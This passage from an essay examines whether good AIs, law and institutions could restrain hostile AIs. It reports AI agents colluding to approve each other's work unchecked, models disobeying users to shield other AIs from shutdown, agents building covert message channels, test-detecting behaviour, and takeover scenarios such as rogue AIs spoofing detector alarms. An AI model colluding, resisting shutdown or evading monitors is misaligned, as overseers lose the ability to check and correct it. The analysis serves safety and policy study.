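With 87% of the work correct, the penalty has to exceed about 11. If 99% were correct, it would have to exceed 196. The more trustworthy the other AIs usually are, the less an AI gains by checking them, and the easier it is for a rare hostile one to get its work approved.

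"Collusion" is a rather strong word for this behaviour. The agents were not hiding anything harmful, most of what they approved was correct, and the rule gave them no honest way to approve it. The experiment is better evidence of how AIs stop checking one another than of a conspiracy.

Cahyono tested whether the habit could be broken. He let pairs of agents play until they began to collude, saved their histories, and restarted each pair with one change. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted work without the log.

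| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

He also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one, which is close to testing whether a good AI can restrain a bad one. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log. Its partner became somewhat stricter in two of the three models but still accepted the newcomer's work in 56% to 99% of verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer usually started accepting work without the log too. Even when the newcomer was a different model from its partner, the pair was colluding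 again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

This result qualifies Drexler's argument. Using different models gives little protection if they all earn the same reward for the same shortcut, so their tasks and incentives have to differ too. The effect of wiping the agents' memories supports his advice to limit what they remember, though Luo and colleagues object that memory makes agents useful over long jobs.

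Both studies also found ways to reduce collusion. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, pairs that had been colluding started to check properly, and they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Luo and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for the evidence behind its verdicts rather than for guessing correctly, which cut collusion from 65% of rounds to 1%. The trained model also refused to collude with an untrained partner, but the partner's behaviour did not improve, which suggests that a good AI of this kind would not join in but would not reform the others either.

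Agents can also collude through private channels, including ones they create themselves. *Colosseum* (2026) tested AIs that were supposed to work as a team, and gave some of them a private channel. In Cahyono's summary, such a channel lets agents form coalitions that gain at the team's expense. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such channel, so they made a message board out of a store of software packages. According to Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another.

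A majority that polices itself must also be willing to act against its own members. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their users to protect another AI from being shut down, without being asked to. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The scenarios were artificial, and an AI that protects a harmless AI might still act against a murderous one. But in a real emergency, it might have to judge quickly whether the other AI was harmless.

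### Time to form a coalition

Foragers have time to agree on what to do about a would-be bully. They gossip about him for months, compare what each of them has seen, and can usually stop him with ridicule alone. Boehm found that they have much more trouble with someone who is already feared, because he may kill the first person who speaks against him. Such a man can control a band for a long time, even though everyone wants to be rid of him.

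AIs could compare evidence in seconds, which should help them form a coalition faster than people do. But they belong to different owners. A company may not want to share its records with a competitor, or may prefer to let someone else's AI take the risk of fighting. The owners also have to agree on who the enemy is, which was unclear for days after the attack on Hugging Face.

Delay is very dangerous if the attacker is growing. Suppose a hostile AI controls one computer at first and doubles the number every hour. If the coalition takes 12 hours to act, it faces about 4,000 computers (2¹²), and if it takes 24 hours, nearly 17 million. Even a 99% majority at the beginning would not help much if the coalition needed a day to get permission to act.

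Owners could save time by agreeing in advance to share warnings and to let their AIs act together when certain signs appear. But a coalition that acts quickly can make mistakes. Boehm's sources include cases of people killing supposed witches, who were often just unusually stingy or aggressive. A band that makes such a mistake kills one person, but if thousands of AIs judged the same false evidence in the same way, they could disable the computers of a hospital or a whole company before anyone had checked.

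### The armed bystander

People sometimes shorten Altman's argument to the slogan that the answer to a bad guy with an AI is a good guy with an AI. It adapts a claim the National Rifle Association made famous in 2012, that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Researchers have data on how often a good guy with a gun stops a bad one.

The ALERRT Center at Texas State University trains police to respond to shootings in which someone tries to kill several people in a public place, and it keeps records of these attacks. *Who Stops a 'Bad Guy With a Gun'?*, a 2022 New York Times article by Buchanan and Leatherby, draws on those records and covers 433 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2021.

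| How the attack ended | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fled, surrendered or committed suicide | 238 | 55% |
| Police shot or subdued the attacker | 131 | 30% |
| Bystanders physically subdued the attacker | 42 | 10% |
| A bystander shot the attacker | 22 | 5% |

Bystanders stopped almost twice as many attacks by physical force as by shooting. Of the 22 who shot an attacker, ten were security guards or off-duty police officers and 12 were ordinary citizens. But the figures depend on what researchers count. The Crime Prevention Research Center, whose founder John Lott favours wider gun carrying, includes many incidents missing from the FBI's list. It estimates that armed citizens stopped about a third of attacks between 2014 and 2021, compared with about 4% on the FBI's count. Neither count can include attacks that would-be attackers abandoned because they feared an armed victim.

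That possible deterrent effect should show up in overall crime rates. Donohue, Aneja and Weber tested this in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2019). Right-to-carry laws require the authorities to let most adults carry a concealed handgun. For each state that adopted one, they combined data from other states into an artificial comparison state whose crime rate had followed the same path before the law. They estimated that ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than it would have been without the law. The question remains contentious in American politics. Lott had earlier found that such laws reduced crime, but Donohue and colleagues had many more years of data.

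Later research by Donohue and other colleagues on 47 large cities suggested some reasons. After the laws took effect, thieves stole about 35% more guns, and the police solved a smaller share of violent crimes. Even if almost all permit holders were law-abiding, the laws could still increase crime because some of their guns were stolen. The hackers who hijacked Binance's own AI tool in October 2026 similarly used a defender's equipment.

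People who come to help can also mistake an armed bystander for the attacker. In Arvada, Colorado, in 2021, Johnny Hurley shot a gunman who had just killed a police officer. Another officer arrived, saw Hurley holding a rifle and killed him. Other defenders could make the same mistake about an AI that breaks into computers to stop an attack, particularly if they react automatically.

These findings are evidence against the assumption that spreading a weapon among mostly good people must make everyone safer. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. A gun can't block a bullet, but an AI can find and repair the weakness that an attacker was going to use. It can also keep watch all day, while an armed citizen has to happen to be nearby. On the other hand, more than half of the shootings ended because the attacker fled, gave up or committed suicide, and people can't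 expect that of a rogue AI whose goal is to survive. An AI may also have goals of its own, which a gun doesn't, so a good owner isn't enough to make an AI good.

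## Whether law and institutions could restrain AIs as they restrain people

Altman said that the "collective force" of good people keeps the bad ones in check. In a foraging band that force is the neighbours, but in a modern city few people depend on a stronger and kinder person nearby for their safety. They depend mostly on institutions such as police forces, courts and identity records, which make crime risky and difficult. A majority of good AIs would therefore provide only part of what keeps people safe, and institutions that can restrain AIs would have to provide the rest.

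Institutions are also attractive because they don't require anyone to be perfectly good. James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), a defence of the new US Constitution, that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." Rulers aren't angels either, so he wanted a government that could control the public but would also have to control itself. If something similar worked for AIs, people could live safely among AIs that were only partly aligned, and premise 3 would matter much less.

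### What institutions need from the people they restrain

Most restraints begin with finding out who did something. A person has one body, and its fingerprints don't change, so an old police record still leads to the right suspect. An AI's owner can run a thousand copies of it, retrain it overnight or move it to a new account. Investigators might not be able to tell which copy broke the law, or whether punishing one copy would affect the others.

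Law enforcement also depends on being able to find and hold the offender. A few officers can usually overpower a suspect because people are roughly equal in strength, and a prisoner can't commit burglaries elsewhere. A court could have a company's AI switched off more easily than it could have a person imprisoned, but the order wouldn't affect a copy running on computers that nobody knew about.

Deterrence works on people who have something to lose and think the police will probably catch them. Suppose a theft would bring in $10,000, and the punishment would be as bad for the thief as losing $50,000. Theft doesn't pay if the police catch 30% of thieves, because the average loss is $15,000, but it does pay if they catch only 10%, because the average loss falls to $5,000. An AI might not fear the punishment. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that if an AI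 already expects its owner to switch it off or retrain it, no penalty can make its prospects worse.

Reputation can restrain people when they deal with one another repeatedly under the same names. It might work unusually well on a commercial AI, since a fault that one customer discovers warns everyone who uses the same model. It would do little to restrain a rogue AI that could open a new account for every deal.

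Madison relied on rivalry between officials: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The president, Congress and the courts each have powers that the others need and reasons to defend their own. This requires officials with separate ambitions, and if copies of one model did the work of all three branches, they might all have the same ambition.

Human institutions have to restrain only a small minority of people. The United States has two or three police officers for every thousand inhabitants, which is enough because most people wouldn't rob or kill even if they could get away with it. Nobody knows what share of AIs would be as willing to obey the law, and a single fault in a popular model could produce millions of offenders at once.

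### Peace without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about an AI's values and more about the law it lives under. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he compares robots with foreigners. People may fear foreigners because they are strange, because they may get rich and outbid locals for things like houses with a sea view, or because they may start wars or steal. Hanson thinks strangeness is a poor reason today, because trade, contracts and treaties let people live peacefully with others who look, talk and act differently. The two sides don't need the same values, as long as each knows what behaviour to expect from the other.

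Hanson thinks people have reduced war and theft mainly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring important acts, with little help from empathy. He thinks they should use the same methods with AIs. He also recommends that people and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that natural alliances include members of both groups.

Hanson expects that once AIs are far more capable than people, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours law-abiding enough to respect their savings. In an extremely rich economy, even a small income from savings could pay for a comfortable life. Hanson mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. Unlike horses, people can own property, but many own very little. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and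 Duettmann therefore suggest an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space.

Property rights protect people only if AIs still respect them when AIs are the stronger side. The researcher Katja Grace at first thought this unlikely but later saw how it might happen. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone strong enough to rob the weak faces the group, which is stronger. A member who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority, and anyone who hears of the plan may report it. Even a successful robbery sets a precedent, and some of the robbers may be robbed next.

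A simple calculation shows how strong that fear has to be. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all resources, and a number of equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs take everything people have and divide it equally, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent then gives each AI a probability *q* of losing everything in a later robbery, an AI can expect to have

(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*)

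times its original wealth. It loses on average whenever *q* is greater than *h*. If people own 5% of everything, a 5% risk of being the next victim is enough to protect them, but if they own half, the risk has to be 50%. The example ignores the cost of the fight and the value of trade, both of which would help people.

The protection disappears if *q* is close to zero, which would happen if every AI could see that the robbery would stop with humans. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, with no obvious line where the law might stop applying. The 20 superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example would have such a line, because they could verify one another's promises but not a human's. Grace also notes that human law may owe some of its stability to compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack. The argument fails completely if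 a single AI, or a small group of AIs that can easily reach an agreement, is stronger than everyone else combined.

Laws have a practical advantage over values because outsiders can check whether an AI obeys them. An auditor can find out whether an AI moved money without permission, but nobody can yet reliably find out whether it cares about the people who own the money.

### Rival AIs as witnesses and police

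The science-fiction writer David Brin argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying. He wants people to make AIs compete and report one another's misdeeds. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* calls this arrangement "reciprocal accountability" and credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an early version of it.

*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) lists three forms that most experts expect AI to take: a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine. Brin thinks all three lead to disaster, and prefers a world of separate AIs that others can hold responsible for what they do. Each would need a lasting name and an address in the physical world. This is a sensible answer to the problem of identification. Banks and cloud companies could refuse to deal with an AI without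 such an identity, and an AI that had broken the law couldn't start again under a new name.

Powerful AIs might not agree to be accountable, but Brin (2026) suggests a reason they would. They will see that the universe looks empty, and may infer that most civilisations stagnated because one power monopolised control and made everyone think alike. They might then prefer the competitive kind of society that produced them. This argument is ingenious but very speculative, because an AI could draw many other conclusions from the apparent emptiness, and an AI that expected to hold the monopoly itself would have less reason to fear one.

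The experiments on collusion point to a more immediate difficulty, which is that AIs often stop checking one another when they don't benefit from it. Brin's informers would need rewards for accurate reports, and people would need an independent way to tell which reports were accurate.

Peterson and colleagues want to use rivalry on a larger scale. They regard civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, in which people, companies, states and machines make requests of one another. It has no overall goal, but people mostly take part in exchanges they expect to benefit from, so it tends to change in ways that help some of them without hurting others. Peterson and colleagues would rather spread advanced AI through this system, with many owners and purposes, than rely on one AI with ideal goals. They argue that people who try to design a perfect ruler are repeating an old mistake of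 political philosophers, who spent centuries asking who should rule before anyone asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

Their model is the US Constitution. In their view, its framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than to produce the best possible government, and the system kept most of its integrity for 150 years. They concede that the framers knew much about human nature and political history, whereas designers of AI have less knowledge to draw on. They also accept that checks and balances slow decisions. The delay is reasonable when the checks slow everyone down, but a deadlocked group of AIs would be little use against an attacker outside the system.

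For controlling individual agents, human or artificial, Peterson and colleagues list six techniques:

- choosing which agents may do a task
- inspecting how they work inside
- giving them only the access that the task needs
- explaining the request clearly
- rewarding cooperation
- monitoring the results and sharing what they show about each agent

Any of these techniques can fail, but they can make up for one another's weaknesses. Limiting an agent's access, for example, doesn't stop it from misusing the access it has, but a reward that depends on the result can make misuse less attractive. Developers already use versions of all six on AI, though inspection is still unreliable. The techniques work only on agents that somebody has agreed to employ, so they would be much less useful against a rogue AI.

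### The example of the corporation

Peterson and colleagues find it encouraging that civilisation has survived large corporations and states. LeCun has also compared AIs with corporations, which the law more or less restrains. The comparison has some merit, because a corporation is an artificial agent that can do things no single employee could, and it may pursue profit even if all its employees are kind.

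*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how American law designs corporations to obey the law, as well as punishing them when they break it. A state grants a corporate charter only for lawful purposes, and a court can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors violate their legal duties if they deliberately make their company break the law. They must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company, and people who commit certain offences can lose the right to run one.

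Nearly all these measures work through people. A company needs employees to carry out a crime, and they can refuse, talk to a journalist or go to prison. A company made up entirely of AIs would have no such employees. Yudkowsky also thought that people's intelligence combines poorly. In a Twitter exchange with LeCun in 2023, he doubted that all Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A corporation may therefore be much more powerful than a person without being much cleverer, so the law's success in restraining corporations is weak evidence that it could restrain a superintelligence.

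The law has a mixed record of restraining corporations. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. This went on for years, until university researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. Regulators then made the company pay tens of billions of dollars, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison, but these penalties came after the harm was done. Developers who test AIs have the same problem as those regulators, since some models behave better when they detect a test.

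A strong enough corporation can also escape control for much longer. Britain's East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 by the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. Parliament first tried to regulate it seriously in 1773 but didn't end its rule until 1858. Bengio says powerful companies exploit loopholes and lobby for favourable laws. An AI could do the same much faster, and people might not have 85 years to correct their mistakes.

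### AIs that obey the law by design

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that AIs need obedience to the law built in more thoroughly than corporations do. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They model this on human agents, who under American law generally have to follow the instructions of the person they work for, but only lawful ones. They call an AI without that limit a "henchman".

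O'Keefe and colleagues explain the difference with two ideas from legal philosophy. In 1897 the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid its penalties. H.L.A. Hart described people who take the "internal point of view", treating a rule as a reason to act even when nobody is watching. A henchman resembles Holmes's bad man and breaks the law whenever it expects to gain more than it would lose. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can build an AI that behaves as if it had accepted the rules, whatever is or isn't going on in its mind.

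Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. Current models can read laws in ordinary language, look up recent cases and reason about them with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on AIs without making them legal persons with full rights. This has some precedent. Hernandez Delgado (2025) points out in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that Spanish law already recognises certain entities that are not legal persons.

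Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, also favours putting law first in alignment. One attraction is legitimacy, because a company that gives its AI values chooses them itself, while laws, at least in a democracy, come from a public process that people can try to change. The public can also read the law in advance, so it has a better idea of what the AI should do.

However, a law-following AI is still an aligned AI, so its developers have to make the training work. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AIs to follow the law by default. Kouremetis found cheating even under the strictest instructions, which suggests that understanding a rule is much easier than reliably keeping it. A malicious builder would skip the training. The law also has gaps. A company that poisoned a river before anyone had banned the chemical broke no law, and a very capable AI could discover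 new kinds of harm long before legislators thought to forbid them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as "plausibly desirable".

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some legal rights as a way to restrain an AI that, like Holmes's "bad man", has its own goals and obeys the law only when that serves them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that how AIs treat people will depend significantly on how people treat AIs.

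At present AIs are property. A company can legally switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the police will help if the AI resists. The AI therefore has a reason to disable people before they can act. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack on it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs in the model are only illustrative.

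| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in either case, so it attacks. People reason in the same way, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

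Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose, so the AI would expect them to take the right away when it suited them. Salib and Goldstein instead propose three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. No court could enforce a contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small bargains, such as a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and would lose those gains in a war.

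Suppose future trade is worth *T* to each side. Lasting peace is then worth 3,000 + *T*, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so peace with a peaceful partner is better when *T* is more than 2,000. But attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so each side has to trust the other. With *T* = 3,000, keeping the peace is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to keep it too. With *T* = 7,000, a likelihood of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly to build this trust.

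Trade also requires people to have something to sell to an AI that does everything better than they do. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it valued more. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark".

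Fines can work on AIs once they have property that courts can take away. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs might have to report how they used computing power, and the law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. The size of a fine would depend on how much the violation could help an AI escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm. AIs would have no general right to privacy, because they could use it to hide new abilities, and no general right to copy themselves, because they could soon greatly outnumber people.

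An AI with rights could invest its earnings and become strong enough to do without people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would then make the eventual conflict worse, and that rights can't restrain an AI that could already win a war with almost no losses. They still favour rights because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to attack. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If people could keep such AIs under control for another decade while they worked on alignment, granting rights early would give up that control in return for a peace that lasts only while people are useful.

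### How many failures a society can survive

Even among people, institutions limit harm without eliminating it. According to the FBI, the American murder rate in 2024 was about 5 per 100,000 people, or roughly 17,000 deaths. The police cleared about 61% of murders, usually by arresting and charging someone. The worldwide homicide rate was about 5.8 per 100,000 in 2021, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Societies survive these failures because each one does limited damage. Most murderers kill one person, and the police and courts continue to function afterwards.

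If a single failure could kill everyone, institutions that restrain AIs would have to be far more reliable than those that restrain people. If defenders stop each of 1,000 independent attempts with probability 0.99, the chance that none succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they stop each with probability 0.999, the chance is about 0.37. The table gives the chance that no attempt succeeds for different numbers of attempts.

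| Chance of stopping each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A police force that stopped 99% of murder attempts would be remarkably successful. If 1,000 people each tried to kill one victim, about ten would succeed. But if 1,000 attempts to cause human extinction each had the same 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and humanity would die out.

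The table may overstate the risk because it assumes that attempts are independent. If all 1,000 attackers use the same method, and the defence has a 99% chance of working against it, there is a 99% chance that every attempt fails. But attackers who learn from one another's failures would raise the risk, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

Ordinary law enforcement could also help by reducing the number of attempts. In the table, reducing attempts from 1,000 to 10 raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to 90%, even if the defence is no better at stopping each one. Deterrence, licences and control of dangerous materials can all help with this, and they work on the people who might build or misuse an AI even if they don't work on the AI.

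### Acting after a first disaster

Institutions also improve after they fail. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates preparing for a threat but loves reacting once it has arrived, citing the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers where reacting after the first disaster would be too late.

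By this test, Alexander sees no need to fight for a ban on open weights. He argues that criminals using open models for hacking may do billions of dollars of damage, but governments will step in long before the internet collapses. He makes the same argument about biological terrorism, where the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, and an attacker who would have killed one person with anthrax will kill two. Alexander expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

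Alexander admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempts between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. That increase takes about nine doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes two months. If serious attempts occur at random, once every three years on average, there is a 61% chance that none falls within those 18 months. If they occur once every three months on average, the chance is only about 0.2%. Alexander thinks that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention anyway.

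The events of 2026 give Alexander's prediction only modest support. After the Hugging Face incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, but in November Amodei was still proposing only a legal speed limit. The United States had not banned open weights by early December in response to the Binance theft in October, though that may have been too soon for a new law, and AI played only a small part in the theft. Still, a loss of billions of dollars was evidently not enough by itself to cause the panic Alexander expects.

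Governments may also respond to the wrong danger. A ban on open weights after a wave of hacking could make crime harder, but it wouldn't restrain an AI inside a leading laboratory.

Alexander doesn't expect a warning before an AI takeover. Like the Japanese before Pearl Harbor, a hostile AI would try to avoid alarming its victims until it was ready, and a superintelligence would be less likely to misjudge its chances. He therefore wants people to prepare in advance, especially as alignment research could take years.

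If AI improves gradually, people might still get a warning, because an AI could try to escape or seize power while it was too weak to succeed. The Hugging Face incident showed what an early attempt might look like, although it was not one itself. In a hard takeoff, the first AI to try might already be able to succeed, and institutions would have no time to learn from the attempt.

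## Who may use a defending AI, and against whom

If a hostile AI's first attempt to seize power might succeed, a defending AI has to stop it before the attempt begins. Premise 6 is that people will let the defender act and that nobody will abuse it. The premise is easy enough to accept for an AI that guards its owner's computers, but much harder for one that has to stop dangerous AIs wherever they are.

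Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and one day to carry out, and the defender needs three days to respond. If the defender waits for the attack to begin, its response will finish two days after the attack does. Watching the preparations from the start would give it almost two months to spare, but it would have to see inside laboratories, data centres and private networks, nearly all of which belong to people who are doing nothing wrong.

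Surveillance may not be enough, since a hostile AI's early moves can look like ordinary work. A defender that can't tell which AI projects are dangerous can be sure of stopping the dangerous ones only by stopping them all. People who wanted protection against attacks would then be asking for the power to forbid other people's research. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its worldwide surveillance and robots, would have had that power from the start.

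This drift is not inevitable. The pressure to act early comes only from attacks that might leave nobody able to respond, and most computer break-ins would still leave someone able to.

### Pivotal acts

The idea of defence extends furthest in what Yudkowsky and others call a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, defines it as a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The people he argued with in 2022 mostly meant that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI.

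Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that nothing milder would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent every other laboratory from building AGI. Such an AI could improve public debate about AI, for example, but a careless company might still destroy the world six months later.

Some of Critch's objections in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) concern the years in which a laboratory is only planning the act. It would have to hire people who were willing to threaten other companies, sabotage their computers or destroy their hardware. They would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and as the team grew they would begin to distrust one another. If they built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

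Other laboratories would hear of the plan, if only from staff who changed jobs. They would then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to hurry to act first. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear counts as greater enmity. If the leading team is 0.3 ahead, a plan that raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would increase the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, even if nobody carried it out.

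Critch also rejects the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group should therefore destroy the others' hardware, because it doesn't have to act alone. Well before it has AGI, it can show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders can help regulate everyone else.

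One reader replied that supporters of pivotal acts are just more pessimistic about persuading governments, rather than mistaken in their logic, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Whether governments can be persuaded does seem to be the main disagreement, and the events of 2026 support each side a little. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography before they told the public, much as Critch would have advised, and the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. But in November a legal limit on the pace of AI development was still only a proposal.

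Another reader suggested that technical and political ability can replace each other. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technical advantage. Real developers are somewhere in between, so the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. No large laboratory in 2026 could count on even a one-month lead over its closest rivals, so any of them would need a great deal of political support.

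Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a worldwide network of devices. These devices could use electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that damage electronics) to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AIs. One company might design the devices while different governments install them. He thinks this would be safer than a single act because it would happen piece by piece, and easier because no one actor would be threatening to change the whole world.

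In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. Another reader pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AIs would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. The AI might delay the alarm until it had shielded some computers from the pulses, or send a false signal that a device had fired.

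These replies weaken the case for the immune system as a device more than the case for sharing the work. Any method of stopping every rogue AI would need a great deal of monitoring, whoever ran it. If several countries ran it, each could at least refuse to take part in an abuse.

### Authority over other people's computers

Most pivotal acts would also be crimes. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids breaking into or damaging someone else's computer, with no general exception for victims who strike back. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar. A defending AI that obeys both its owner and the law can clean its owner's machines, warn other people and call the police. Hugging Face stayed within those limits in July 2026 when it rebuilt its own computers. It had no right to follow the attacking agents back to OpenAI's systems and disable them there.

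A well-meant break-in in August 2003 shows why such laws are useful. Somebody released Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that deleted a harmful worm named Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch against it. Welchia produced so much traffic that it clogged many of the networks it was supposed to protect, including one at the US State Department. Its author had apparently chosen the right target and a suitable fix, but had no way to know how the fix would affect thousands of unfamiliar networks.

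Governments have more authority over other people's computers than private owners do. In April 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of computers, without asking the owners first, and delete programs that hackers had left on them. The warrant covered only those programs, so the FBI did not repair the vulnerabilities that had let the hackers in. A defending AI could work the same way, under a court order that named what it could remove. But the FBI acted about six weeks after Microsoft announced the vulnerabilities, and only on computers in the United States.

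An American warrant has no force against a laboratory abroad. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training an AI is not an armed attack. Many lawyers think a state may also strike first if an attack is about to happen. The traditional test comes from Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state in 1841, who required a need for self-defence that leaves "no moment for deliberation". A foreign project that might produce a dangerous AI next year does not meet this test, because there is still time to deliberate.

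Legislatures could give a defending AI more authority. Firefighters may break down a stranger's door because the law gives them that power in advance and holds them responsible for how they use it. A similar law could let a public agency disconnect a dangerous AI and compensate the owners of any system it disconnected by mistake. Critch would probably approve, since he wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet. He objects to AGI developers planning to do it themselves.

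### Waiting for approval

Somebody must still decide when the defending AI uses its authority. If a person has to approve each action, a hostile AI can act many times while the defending AI waits. If the defending AI acts without approval, nobody controls it when its mistakes could do the most harm.

A natural compromise is to let the AI act alone only when waiting would cost more than a mistake. Suppose a person takes an hour to answer, a hostile system would do $20 million of damage in that hour, and disabling a harmless system by mistake would do $5 million. If *p* is the probability that the system is hostile, it is better to act at once when

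20*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 0.2. If the system also runs a group of hospitals, so that disabling it by mistake would do $180 million of damage, *p* has to be above 0.9.

However, the defender would have to estimate these numbers during an attack. A defender with bad goals could exaggerate the danger whenever it wanted to act alone, and even an honest one could be wrong, particularly if an enemy had planted evidence to make a harmless system look hostile. The rule therefore lets the AI decide what counts as an emergency, which is the decision people most need to control.

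It helps to give the defender actions that are cheap to reverse. If wrongly disconnecting a system for an hour costs only $1 million, acting at once is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.05. The defender could disconnect the system on its own and leave people to decide within the hour whether to go further. This works well if the hostile AI is running in one place, but less well if it has copies elsewhere, because they will keep spreading while people deliberate.

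Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee control. An operator who receives a request every ten seconds will soon approve them without reading them. People could instead give a general order in advance, such as to disconnect any system that is copying itself onto other people's computers. But they would not control each use of that order, and the AI would have to understand what they meant by it.

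### What developers have chosen

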